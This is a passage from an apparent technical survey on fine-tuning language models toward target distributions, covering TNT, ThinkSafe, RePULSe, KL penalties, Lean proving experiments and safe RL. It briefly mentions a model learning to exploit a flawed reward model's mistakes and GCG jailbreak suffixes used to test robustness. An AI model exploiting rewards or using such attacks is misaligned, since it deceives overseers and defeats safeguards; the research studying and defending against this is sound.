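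Zhang and colleagues also tried the common approach of removing bad examples from the training data and fine-tuning on the rest. This reduced T5's hallucination rate only to 13.6%, with a BLEU of 48.0, so it changed the model slightly more than TNT did and reduced hallucinations much less.

TNT trains the model towards the distribution that masking produces, which matches the I-projection over whole texts only where masking is exact. Zhang and colleagues state that a model which matches every token target also matches the I-projection, but this is true only in that case. They also note a possible fix, estimating the chance that each partial text will end up permitted and building the token targets from these estimates.

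TNT doesn't suppress bad tokens that nobody has marked, and it can make them more likely. When a marked insult is removed, rescaling raises the probability of unmarked insults that could replace it. At positions with no marked token, the target keeps the base model's probabilities, including those of bad tokens. These experiments generated text by always choosing the most likely token, so a bad token that was only the second choice at a position was never marked there, and the loss trained the model to keep its probability. Developers can add more marks later, in any order, but they first have to find the failures.

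*Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) gets its negative signal from a model conditioned to reason badly, which avoids marking mistakes by hand. But bad reasoning consists mostly of ordinary words and punctuation, so some of the tokens this model makes likely are not mistakes. Applying the unlikelihood loss to all of them would destabilise training, because the loss grows without limit as a token's probability approaches 1.

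### Targets for whole answers

*ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park et al., 2026) applies the I-projection to whole answers to restore the safety training that reasoning models often lose as they learn to solve harder problems. For each prompt, the ideal target is the model's own distribution of answers, conditioned on passing a safety classifier. The developer samples answers from a frozen copy of the model, discards those that fail, and fine-tunes the model on the rest.

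For harmless prompts, this gives exact samples from the target. If the classifier accepts a share Z of the original model's answers to a prompt, the target's average on any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, differs from the original model's by at most 1 − Z. With 98% acceptance, the target's accuracy can't be more than two percentage points lower, though imperfect training may reduce the trained model's accuracy further.

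For harmful prompts, few answers may pass, so Lee and colleagues add an instruction stating that the prompt is harmful and the model should refuse. This changes the proportions among the accepted answers, as prompting did in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Let v(y) be the factor by which the instruction multiplies the probability of answer y. The divergence of the resulting target from the I-projection is at most log(1+V), where V is the variance of v over the I-projection divided by the square of v's mean. If the instruction makes every acceptable answer ten times as likely, V is zero and the target equals the I-projection.

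ThinkSafe reduced the share of harmful responses from Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba, from 52.7% to 28.7% on HarmBench and from 36.1% to 9.6% on StrongReject, two sets of harmful requests. Refusals of harmless requests rose only from 1.2% to 2.0%, and the average score on four reasoning tests barely changed, falling from 64.9% to 64.4%. SafeChain, which trains on safe answers from a larger model, lowered the reasoning score to 60.9% and raised the harmful share on StrongReject to 57.5%. After ThinkSafe training, the model still gave harmful answers to more than a quarter of the HarmBench requests, although the training data contained no answers that the classifier judged unsafe.

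Two other methods from 2026 set an explicit target. *TILDE* (2026) removes a concept from an image generator by capping the average evidence of that concept in the images for each prompt, which gives an exponential tilt. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) deals with requests that an attacker has rewritten to get past a model's refusals. When the model's response to a rewritten request is harmful, the target is its own distribution for the original request, which it refuses by default. This target is not an I-projection, because it replaces the whole distribution of answers to the rewritten request, including any safe ones. A separate term keeps the model close to its starting behaviour on harmless prompts.

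### Why training stalls on rare failures

Reinforcement learning doesn't need a collection of bad examples, because the model generates its own outputs during training and a reward model scores them. But training directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when the model produces that output. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that progress therefore slows as bad outputs become rarer. If one output in a million is bad and each batch contains 250 outputs, a bad one appears on average once in 4,000 batches.

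Short tests can also miss rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), some queries produced harmful outputs only after 10,000 or more samples.

Larger batches only partly solve the problem. Suppose training adjusts the logits directly, with a fixed step size, and uses the exact average gradient at every step. A bad output influences that average in proportion to its probability h, so log h falls at a rate roughly proportional to h. Each halving of h then takes about twice as many steps as the one before, and reducing h to one in a million takes about 1,000 times as many steps as reducing it to one in a thousand.

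One alternative is to maximise the average reward of only the worst outputs, such as the worst 1%. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this approach, known as conditional value at risk. However, if the outputs come from the model itself, training has to discard 99% of them, and failures much rarer than 1% are still mostly absent from the 1% that remain.

### RePULSe

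Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model q to find the bad outputs. At each update, q writes several outputs for each prompt. RePULSe weights them so that they approximate samples from

σ(y) ∝ π(y) exp(λ r(y)),

where π is the current model, r is the reward and λ is negative. This is an exponential tilt of the current model towards low reward, so the heaviest weights go to outputs that are bad and that π is still fairly likely to produce. RePULSe trains q towards σ by minimising KL(σ‖q), a mass-covering fit, so that q learns many kinds of bad output instead of a single one. The main model π then writes its own batch, and its parameters move in the direction

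average over π of [(r(y) − r̄) ∇ log π(y)] − α × average over σ of [∇ log π(y)],

where r̄ is a reference level such as the average reward. The first term is ordinary reinforcement learning, which maintains the reward. The second makes the bad outputs less likely, and α sets its strength.

The second term is the negative-likelihood loss. Zhao and colleagues chose it over the unlikelihood loss, whose gradient is u/(1−u) times as large for a token with probability u, or about a thousandth as large when that probability is one in a thousand. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026), which uses the unlikelihood loss to train a parser to avoid invalid tokens, also finds that the added gradient vanishes as those tokens become rare. The negative-likelihood gradient stays strong, so each halving of a bad output's probability takes about the same number of steps. But for the same reason,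 it can keep shifting probability towards the most likely outputs after the bad ones have almost disappeared.

Zhao and colleagues also tried ordinary reinforcement learning on the bad samples, rewarding each relative to their average. This failed because it raised the probability of outputs that were bad but not the worst.

#### The two-token test

The first experiment was small enough for Zhao and colleagues to compute the probability of a bad output exactly. DistilGPT2, a small language model, continued the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A continuation counted as bad if it contained any token from a fixed list, mostly swear words. They added the probability that the first token is on the list to the probability that the first is not but the second is. This required running the model once for each of about 50,000 possible first tokens.

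Two standard algorithms, PPO and a version of REINFORCE, quickly reduced this probability but then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. By the end, the main model had learned to avoid the listed words but had lost most of its variety. It typically wrote "member member" or "contributor contributor", while q wrote similar phrases that ended in an insult. When Zhao and colleagues added a strong KL penalty (β = 10), the main model wrote more varied phrases, such as "good man", "world leader" and "college professor". With this penalty, RePULSe still reached lower probabilities of a bad output than REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

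#### Larger models and adversarial prompts

In the larger experiments, Zhao and colleagues trained SmolLM-135M-Instruct with outputs of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with outputs of up to 100. The 20,000 training prompts mixed ordinary questions with requests for harmful help. A separate reward model scored the outputs, and those below a very low threshold counted as bad. Each RePULSe update needs samples from both q and π, about twice as many as a standard update. To keep the comparison fair, they gave every method the same total number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model.

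RePULSe nevertheless offered a better trade-off between average return and the probability of a bad output. For the smaller model, the advantage appeared only when bad outputs were rare. A KL penalty in training makes some trade-off unavoidable. The model with the highest possible return still produces some bad outputs, because the base model does and the penalty discourages removing them completely. Any model that produces fewer must therefore have a lower return.

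Zhao and colleagues then attacked the trained models with GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens that, when added to a harmful request, makes a model answer it. They counted an attack as successful if any of 1,000 responses scored below the threshold. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, and for Llama the benefit appeared at higher values of α. The test covered only ten hand-picked requests, so it is weak evidence of general robustness.

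RePULSe's advantage over standard methods also depends on training long enough. With weaker KL penalties, training converges more slowly, and the standard methods did much better than RePULSe because they had made twice as many updates.

### How much RePULSe preserves

TNT and ThinkSafe compute their targets from the original model, while RePULSe recomputes σ from the current model at every step and uses it only to choose which outputs to suppress. RePULSe sets no target for the good outputs, so its second loss does not preserve the ratios between their probabilities in the base model. Only the KL penalty in the first loss can help preserve them.

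We can estimate how much protection this gives from Zhao and colleagues' analysis. On average, the second loss has the same effect as subtracting α exp(λ r(y)) / N from the reward, where N is the average of exp(λ r) over the current model's outputs. This penalty is close to zero for outputs with a high reward, so if training converged perfectly, the ratio of two such outputs' probabilities would change by a factor of about exp(reward difference / β). One extra point of reward would multiply an output's probability relative to the other's by 148 with SmolLM (β = 0.2) and by 1.65 with Llama (β = 2). An I-projection that excluded only the bad outputs would leave both ratios unchanged.

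Finding the failures also remains difficult. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that training a model to produce a rare event is a rare-event problem, because ordinary sampling provides few examples to learn from. Zhao and colleagues expect this to be harder when the original model is well trained.

Methods for measuring rare failures may help developers train against them. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) concentrates its samples on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a bad result, so it needs no second trained model. *Estimating Tail Risks* changes a model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more common, then corrects for the change to estimate their true probability. Both methods only measure failures, but a developer could mark the outputs found this way and train towards a fixed target,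 as TNT does, instead of just lowering their probability.

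## KL-regularised fine-tuning and filtering compared on theorem proving

RePULSe sets no target for the good outputs and relies on a KL penalty to protect them. Developers use the same penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, scores the outputs. Training maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖a),

where r(y) is the reward for output y and β is the price of moving away from the base model. The formula mentions neither a target distribution nor a constraint, but a short calculation recovers both.

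### The target behind the penalty

Let pᵦ be the base model tilted by the reward,

pᵦ(y) = a(y) exp(r(y)/β) / N,

where N makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [pᵦ(y)/a(y)] + β log N. Put this in place of r(y) in J, and the terms with a(y) cancel:

J(π) = β log N − β KL(π‖pᵦ).

The first term is the same for every π, so J is largest when π equals pᵦ. If the network can't represent pᵦ, J is largest at the π it can represent with the smallest KL(π‖pᵦ). KL-regularised fine-tuning is therefore a mode-seeking fit to pᵦ, as Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*.

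The KL penalty therefore sets both the target and the direction of the fit, whereas GDC, the method that rebalanced the biographies, lets the developer choose them separately. A reward with a KL penalty can also express a requirement such as "half of the biographies describe women". Korbak and colleagues also say that reward maximisation can't do this because a reward scores one text at a time, but that is true only without the penalty. The tilt for the biographies had λ = 2.53. Once the developer has found this λ, a reward of 1 for each biography of a woman, with β = 1/2.53 = 0.395, gives the same target.

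### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read the formula for pᵦ as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) is the strength of the evidence for y, and pᵦ is the posterior. A random filter can perform this update. It accepts each output y drawn from the base model with probability exp((r(y) − R)/β), where R is the highest possible reward, and the accepted outputs have the distribution pᵦ. In the four-answer example, with a reward of −1 for the harmful answer, 0 for the others and β = 0.59, the filter always accepts a harmless answer and accepts the harmful one 18% of the time.

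On this view, the penalty is necessary even if the reward is perfect and exploration complete, because without it training would collapse onto the highest-scoring text. Korbak and colleagues argue that KL-regularised fine-tuning works because it fits a target distribution. Reward maximisation degenerates without such a target, while GDC works well by fitting one without maximising a reward.

Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the Bayesian account gives little help in choosing β and had not explained why, as Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, the average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖a). Tilting partly explains this relationship. If rewards under the base model follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, tilting the model to a divergence of K nats raises the average reward by s√(2K). But this result compares the optima for different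 values of β, and a model in the middle of training may not be at any of them.

### A price instead of a level

The target pᵦ is also the I-projection of the base model onto the distributions whose average reward is at least that of pᵦ. The penalised objective is the Lagrangian form of that constrained problem, in which a weighted reward term replaces the constraint. Each β therefore corresponds to some required level of average reward, but the developer chooses β, and the resulting level depends on the base model.

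In the four-answer example, β = 0.59 lowers the harmful answer's probability from 10% to the 2% cap. The table shows the effect of the same β on base models that start with a different probability of giving the harmful answer.

| Harmful answers in the base model | Target with β = 0.59 | I-projection onto "at most 2%" |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.5% | 2% |
| 10% | 2% | 2% |
| 1% | 0.19% | 1% (no change) |

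The reward weight is too low for the worst model, and it changes the best model even though that model already meets the requirement. Dymetman makes the same point about pass rates. A 90% pass rate requires β = 0.228 if the base model passes 10% of the time and β = 0.455 if it passes half the time. If the base model already passes 90% of the time, β must be infinite. Dymetman suggests specifying the target pass rate instead, estimating the base model's pass rate from a batch of samples, and calculating β from the two.

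Early RLHF fixed a level of divergence rather than of reward. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues chose a target KL(π‖a) and adjusted β during training. β increases when the divergence is above the target and decreases when it is below, by at most 2% per step (Lambert, *Lecture 10*, from a 2026 course on training language models). Runs with different random seeds then end at about the same divergence, which makes them comparable. Later practice mostly returned to a small fixed β.

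### What happens as β approaches zero

Suppose the reward is 1 for outputs that pass a check and 0 for the rest. As β falls, pᵦ approaches the filtered base model p, which is the I-projection for the hard constraint. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, prove this and give the remaining distance. The total variation distance between pᵦ and p equals the share of pᵦ that still fails,

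(1−Z) e^(−1/β) / [Z + (1−Z) e^(−1/β)].

How quickly the KL-regularised target approaches the filtered distribution as β falls depends heavily on the acceptance rate Z. With β = 0.1, samples from the target fail 0.005% of the time on a problem that the base model solves in half of its attempts, 31% of the time on one it solves once in 10,000 attempts, and 98% of the time on one it solves once in a million. The same β therefore has nearly the same effect as filtering on easy problems, but changes the base model much less than filtering would on very hard ones.

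When β is just above zero, the objective J differs only slightly among distributions that always pass. In the four-answer example, J is higher for the filtered model than for the model that always gives the first answer by β times the difference in their divergences (0.588 nats). When β = 0.001, this gap is only 0.0006, equal to the gain from a rise of 0.06 percentage points in the pass rate.

This matters when the network can't represent the target exactly. Dymetman compares two candidates in an example with five outputs. One passes 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right proportions, with a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. The other passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output, and its distance is 0.54. Their divergences from the base model are 0.44 and 1.22 nats, so J is higher for the second candidate whenever β is below 0.05/0.78,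 or about 0.064. A network can easily memorise one valid output, but to match the proportions of all of them it must coordinate its predictions at every token. Lowering β to bring the trained model closer to the filtered model can therefore move it further away.

### Should the model stay a conditioned version of its base model?

Some alignment researchers doubt that the base model's proportions are worth preserving. They argue that a random action is rarely the best one, so a well-trained model should settle on the output it estimates to be best. If users want ten different answers, the reward function should favour variety, for example by giving credit to an attempt that succeeds where earlier ones failed. On this view, a KL penalty is a temporary aid that keeps the model exploring and stops it from changing faster than developers can correct the reward model. This position is most convincing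 for an agent that acts in the world and must commit to one action at each step.

Their opponents expect the reward to remain flawed. If people can't reliably recognise true answers to hard questions, a model trained to maximise the reward will learn to exploit their mistakes, and the KL penalty limits this by keeping the model close to existing text. The penalty also means the result can still be interpreted as the base model under some condition, which is valuable to anyone who wants a predictor of text and not an agent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) supports this use of the penalty but notes that in practice it often achieves little more than stopping training early at the same divergence from the base model. In one experiment it cites, the penalty increased the reward from the flawed reward model at a given divergence, but not the true reward which that model was meant to approximate.

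Korbak and colleagues argue that a full distribution is useful even for translation and summarisation, where one good output may be enough. They say that it shows how uncertain the model is, and that a system can often improve on the single most likely output by comparing several samples.

Flawed rewards are much less of a concern in theorem proving, because a program can check a formal proof exactly. Variety also has measurable value, because a prover can attempt a theorem many times and needs to succeed only once. A rare line of proof is therefore worth keeping in case the common ones fail.

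### The Lean experiments

Kruszewski and colleagues trained models to write proofs in Lean, a language whose software verifies proofs. Their base model was DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a seven-billion-parameter model already trained to complete Lean code. They used about 10,000 solvable problems from a public collection, the Lean Workbook, and held out 200 of them for testing. The target for each theorem is the base model's distribution over proofs, conditioned on Lean accepting the proof.

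To approximate this target, they used a family of divergences with an adjustable parameter α between 0 and 1,

D_α(π, p) = [1 − Σ π(y)^α p(y)^(1−α)] / [α(1−α)].

The divergence approaches the mass-covering KL(p‖π) as α approaches 0 and the mode-seeking KL(π‖p) as α approaches 1. It stays finite for values in between, so the filtered model can serve directly as the target.

They also prove that the divergence splits into two parts. If m is the share of π's proofs that are correct, and π₊ is π conditioned on correctness, then

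D_α(π, p) = (1 − m^α) / [α(1−α)] + m^α D_α(π₊, p).

The first part depends only on accuracy, and the second measures how far the proportions among correct proofs are from the base model's. As α approaches 1, the first part grows without limit and dominates, so training optimises almost entirely for accuracy.

The training algorithm, α-DPG, samples proofs from π and adjusts the model in proportion to (p(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1, relative to the average for the same theorem. If π produces a correct proof one sixteenth as often as the target does, the power term is 16 for α = 0, 8 for α = 0.25, 4 for α = 0.5 and 1.003 for α = 0.999. Low values of α therefore strongly reinforce correct proofs that π produces too rarely, while α = 0.999 treats all correct proofs nearly alike, as plain REINFORCE does. The researchers capped the whole expression at 10 because rare proofs otherwise made training unstable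 when α was 0.5 or less.

The expression also requires Z for each theorem, which was estimated from the four proofs generated in each training step. Estimating Z from 128 samples from the base model instead gave no clear improvement.

The main comparison was with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same problem. The standard GRPO run used no KL penalty, and a second run used one with β = 0.1. Two other baselines change the reward to encourage variety. One adds a bonus for correct proofs that the model finds unlikely. The other, pass@k training, rewards a group of attempts if at least one succeeds, much as critics of KL penalties recommend.

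The researchers sampled 256 proof attempts per test theorem from each model. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, averaged over the theorems.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Theorems proved, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.3% | 86.5% | 173 |
| GRPO, β = 0 | 70.0% | 81.0% | 162 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% | 174 |
| GRPO with bonus for unlikely proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% | 172 |
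| Pass@k training | 55.9% | 87.5% | 175 |
| α-DPG, α = 0 | 61.8% | 88.0% | 176 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% | 172 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% | 163 |

GRPO without a penalty raised the success rate of a single attempt by almost 15 percentage points but proved 11 fewer theorems in 256 attempts. The base model caught up with it at about 16 attempts. This happened because GRPO made many theorems of medium difficulty easy but made others unsolvable within the sampling budget. Losing a theorem that the base model proves in 5% of its attempts barely affects pass@1 but lowers pass@256, because the base model has a 56% chance of proving it within 16 attempts and is almost certain to prove it within 256.

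The proofs also became more alike. Lean proofs consist of commands called tactics, and the entropy of the tactics that a model used for a theorem fell from 2.81 nats for the base model to 1.64 after GRPO, which is like going from 17 equally common tactics to 5. With α = 0.25, the entropy was 2.65 nats. On one theorem that the researchers examined closely, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof in all 16 attempts. The base model already assigned high probability to that proof and to the other models' proofs of the same theorem, which suggests that training mostly reweighted proofs the base model could already produce.

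As the theory predicts, low values of α kept the base model's range, and only three theorems became unsolvable with α = 0.25. The evidence that this setting also extends the range is weaker. It gained seven theorems and lost three, a net gain of four that could easily be due to chance. Results also varied between neighbouring settings, with 169, 172 and 163 theorems proved at α = 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97.

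The experiment also provides less evidence about KL-regularised fine-tuning than its framing suggests. The run that lost the most theorems had no KL penalty, so it had no pᵦ to fit. The run with β = 0.1 finished within three theorems and 1.3 points of pass@1 of the best α-DPG model, and it also made only a few theorems unsolvable. Because the experiment tested only this one strong penalty, it can't show whether varying β would trace the same trade-off as varying α.

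Pass@k training preserved variety but hardly improved the success rate of single attempts. This result doesn't settle whether to put variety in the reward, because the run used 32 attempts per theorem, and therefore an eighth as many theorems per step as GRPO, at half the learning rate. The bonus for unlikely proofs, which also acts through the reward, did as well as α = 0.9.

All the trained models remained far from the target. A perfectly filtered model would never write a wrong proof of a theorem that the base model can prove at all, yet the best pass@1 of any run was 72%. Part of the gap is a failure to generalise, since the test theorems were not in the training set. Rejection sampling from the base model gives exact samples from the target, and the base model's pass@256 is the chance that this succeeds within 256 attempts. Training mainly reduces the number of attempts needed. Kruszewski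 and colleagues point out that the lower accuracy of low-α models could matter more in uses where a wrong output does harm, and they suggest adding a check at generation time, as GUARD does.

They also note that the evidence comes from one task and one base model. They can't say whether low α helps because it has a different optimum or because it takes a different path through training. To find out, they propose raising α gradually during training. If the final model kept more variety than one trained at high α throughout, the path would matter.

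### Whether the target itself is too narrow

Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of variety to the mode-seeking fit and consider the filtered target sound. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) argues that the reward-tilted target causes it. The tilt is exponential in the reward, so when β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer over the other by about 22,000. A perfectly trained model would then give almost all its probability to the top-scoring answers.

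The two explanations apply to different rewards. Graded scores with a small β give a narrow target, so fitting it more closely makes the model narrower. In the Lean experiments, every correct proof earned the same reward, so the target kept the base model's variety, and the model must have lost it during training.

GX-Chen and colleagues object to pass/fail rewards for another reason. Under such rewards, a correct answer that the base model rarely gives stays rare relative to other correct answers. Their remedy, MARA, picks a good answer y* that is common in the base model and gives every other good answer y the reward r(y*) + β log [a(y*)/a(y)], which makes all good answers equally likely under the target. GX-Chen and colleagues report that MARA increased variety without loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

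*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a similar aim. It divides each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so a KL penalty is no longer needed to counteract collapse. Both methods give up the I-projection's guarantee that permitted outputs keep their relative probabilities. This may suit a search for molecules or proofs. It is riskier for prose, where those probabilities reflect much of the quality that the check doesn't test, and a clumsy text that passes would become as likely as a fluent one.

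In experiments on other mathematical tasks, reinforcement learning also reduced variety, but the results conflict on how best to counter this. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) used three measures of how much the correct solutions of small Qwen-2.5 models differ from one another, and in one comparison GRPO lowered all three on all six test sets. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) found that a penalty on KL(π‖a) led to a single style of solution, while a penalty on KL(a‖π) kept several. But in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), the penalty on KL(π‖a) worked better for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, probably because the penalty on KL(a‖π) kept the model more random than is useful for mathematics.

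Swapping the arguments of the penalty does not turn training into a mass-covering fit, as GX-Chen and colleagues warn. It changes the target to

π(y) = β a(y) / (c − r(y)),

where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. With a pass/fail reward, this target also keeps the proportions among passing outputs, but it tolerates many more failures. If the base model passes half the time and β = 0.1, the new target fails 4.8% of the time, against 0.005% for the usual penalty. This may be part of why the swapped penalty preserved variety in one study and hurt accuracy in the other.

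### Best-of-n sampling

A developer can also raise the reward without training by drawing n outputs from the base model and keeping the highest-scoring one. This best-of-n distribution diverges from the base model by at most log n, or about 5.5 nats for n = 256.

For a pass/fail reward with ties broken at random, best-of-n has exactly the form of the KL-regularised optimum. It returns a passing output in the base model's proportions unless all n attempts fail, which happens with probability (1−Z)^n, where Z is the base model's pass rate. Its pass rate is therefore 1 − (1−Z)^n, which equals pass@n. For a problem with Z = 0.1, best-of-16 passes 81% of the time and matches the KL-regularised optimum with β = 0.27. The matching β depends on Z, so it varies between prompts.

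Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, study graded rewards, with no two outputs scoring the same. Let F(r) be the share of the base model's outputs that score below r. Best-of-n multiplies an output's probability density by n F(r)^(n−1), while the tilt multiplies it by a constant times exp(r/β). For n of at least 2, the two factors are equal for every output only if F is exponential in r up to some maximum, so that outputs become exponentially rarer the further they fall below the best score.

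For long outputs, the two methods can be close under much wider conditions. Balasundaram and Rameshwar prove that the per-token divergence between the methods goes to zero as the output grows. They assume that each token depends on a fixed number of earlier ones and that the reward is a sum of local scores. They also require the number of samples, n, to grow exponentially with output length. Matching a tilt that moves 0.01 nats per token over 1,000 tokens requires e^10, or about 22,000, samples, so the result is mainly theoretical for long answers.

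### KL penalties in current training

By 2026, many developers of reasoning models had dropped the penalty on divergence from the base model. According to Lambert, Moonshot AI trained its Kimi models from K2 to K3 without one. GLM-5's developers removed it to speed up improvement. Lambert and colleagues tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the final recipe sets its weight, β, to 0. The public training codebase open-instruct still has a setting of β = 0.05.

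One reason for the change is that a program that checks answers is much harder to exploit than a reward model. A KL penalty limits how far a model can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so developers have less to gain from it when a program checks the answers. Lambert adds that training on a model's own samples tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without the penalty (β = 0).

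Another reason is that long agentic tasks cause a different kind of instability. Training continues while a long attempt is being generated, so several versions of the model may be in use at once. The software that generates text also computes slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In the TMax experiments, there was no instability when a task took fewer than five turns, but it grew once a task took more than ten. Newer methods therefore compare the model being trained with the version that produced the samples, and ignore tokens on which the two differ too much.

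These checks limit each update but not the total distance from the base model, because the reference moves during training. They also don't protect rare correct answers the way a fixed target does. The GRPO run that proved 11 fewer Lean theorems than its base model also had β = 0. Its pass@1 clearly improved, so a developer who watched only that metric would not have noticed the drop.

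## Safety constraints on reinforcement learning policies

When a language model writes a formal proof, the only randomness is in the model's choice of tokens. Each step adds exactly the token the model picks, and the checker always returns the same result for the same proof. In other settings, the environment can also be random. A robot's wheels may slip on one run and grip on the next, and a server may respond differently to the same command. Safety then depends partly on chance outside the policy's control, and filtering out unsafe outcomes no longer gives the right update.

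At each step, an agent observes the state s of the world and chooses an action u. Its policy π(u|s) is the probability that it chooses u in state s, and a(u|s) is the same probability for the base policy. The world then moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′|s,u), which the agent cannot change. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions, and its probability is the product of π(u|s) and P(s′|s,u) over all steps. Each step may have a cost c(s,u), such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. The expected cost is the total cost of a trajectory, averaged over trajectories.

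### Conditioning on safety also conditions the world

Suppose an agent makes a single decision. Action A is always safe, action B fails half the time, and the base policy picks each with probability 1/2. Half of the trajectories use A and a quarter use B without failing, so three quarters are safe. Deleting the failures and rescaling gives A a probability of 2/3 and B 1/3. B never fails in this filtered distribution, but a real agent that picks B a third of the time will still fail in half of those cases, so its failure rate is 1/6.

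The filter changes the environment's outcome probabilities as well as the agent's policy. The filtered trajectories have a relative entropy of −log 0.75, or 0.288 nats, from the original ones. Of this, 0.057 nats come from the change in the agent's choices and 0.231 nats, about four fifths of the total, come from making B work every time. Training can't make B work every time because it changes only the agent's choices.

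The solution is to minimise over policies and leave the world's probabilities fixed. When two policies act in the same world, those probabilities cancel in the ratio inside the logarithm. The divergence between their trajectories is then the sum over steps of

KL(π(·|s)‖a(·|s)),

averaged over the states that the new policy visits. In the example, only a policy that never picks B never fails, so the update removes B, at a relative entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats.

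Developers often train agents to copy the actions in successful trajectories, which amounts to conditioning on success. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that this never lowers the success rate if the new policy copies those actions exactly. For a single decision, the relative gain in success rate equals the χ² divergence between the new and old policies, which is the average squared relative change in the actions' probabilities. In the A/B example, the success rate rises from 3/4 to 5/6, so the relative gain and the χ² divergence are both 1/9. But the policy may hardly change. With two actions that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, one round of conditioning closes only 1% of the gap between the base policy and the better action.

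Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that, under mild assumptions, repeated conditioning converges to the best result achievable with the actions that the initial policy sometimes takes. In the A/B example, each round halves the odds of B, so the failure rate falls from 1/4 to 1/6, 1/10 and 1/18, and is about one in 2,000 after ten rounds. For a single decision, the remaining actions keep their original proportions, so the limit is the same as the projection over policies, but the two can differ when there are several decisions in a random environment. Convergence can be slow. In Russo's example with two nearly equal actions, the better one takes about 230 rounds to reach 99%.

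Conditioning on success is guaranteed never to do harm only if "success" means what the developer wants. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives an example in which it does not. An agent can take a sure reward of 1 or choose one of two gambles. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but returns −2.5 on average. The base policy picks each of the three options equally often, and this gamble produces a third of the trajectories that earn exactly 1. An agent that copies the actions in those trajectories therefore earns −0.17 on average. More data does not help, because filtering removes the gamble's losses however large the dataset is.

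Paster and colleagues' method, ESPER, groups trajectories so that group membership does not depend on the agent's luck, then conditions on the group's average return instead of the return of a single trajectory. On a scale where 1.0 is the highest possible average return, ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambling task, 0.99 on Connect Four against a random opponent, and 0.81 on the puzzle game 2048. Ordinary conditioning on returns scored −0.02, 0.80 and 0.57 on the same tasks. *Skill or Luck?* (2024) separates the effects of skill and luck directly by splitting a trajectory's return into the average return from its starting state, the effect of the agent's actions and the effect of the world's responses.

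### The closest policy that meets a cost limit

Most safety limits for agents concern an expected cost. The closest policy that meets such a limit minimises

KL between the two policies' trajectories + λ × expected cost,

where λ ≥ 0 is just large enough to bring the expected cost down to the limit. One can find it by working backward from the last step. Let S(s′) be the lowest achievable value of this sum from state s′ onward, divided by λ so that it is in units of cost. The soft cost-to-go of action u in state s is

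G(s,u) = c(s,u) + Σ P(s′|s,u) S(s′),

where the sum runs over the world's possible responses. The policy for state s must then minimise KL(π(·|s)‖a(·|s)) plus λ times the average of G. This has the same form as the problem with a constraint on an average, and so has the same kind of solution:

π(u|s) = a(u|s) exp(−λ G(s,u)) / N(s), with S(s) = −(1/λ) log N(s).

N(s) makes the probabilities sum to one, and S is zero after the episode ends. S(s) is a "soft" cost-to-go because it lies between the average of G under the base policy and the lowest G of any action that policy might take. It includes both the cost the agent still expects and the divergence from the base policy needed to avoid further cost.

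Tilting whole trajectories by their total cost gives a similar formula with one difference. The plain average over the world's responses becomes

−(1/λ) log Σ P(s′|s,u) exp(−λ S(s′)),

which treats those responses as though the agent could choose them. As λ grows, only the luckiest response counts.

Suppose the A/B agent may fail at most 5% of the time. B's cost-to-go is 0.5, so λ must be 4.39, which lowers B's probability to 10%. With the same λ, tilting whole trajectories leaves B's probability at 34% and the real failure rate at 17%. Tilting whole trajectories can't lower B's probability below 1/3 for any value of λ.

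| | Probability of B | Real failure rate | KL from the base policy, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 50% | 25% | 0 |
| Copy of the safe trajectories | 33.3% | 16.7% | 0.057 |
| Closest policy with at most 5% failures | 10% | 5% | 0.368 |
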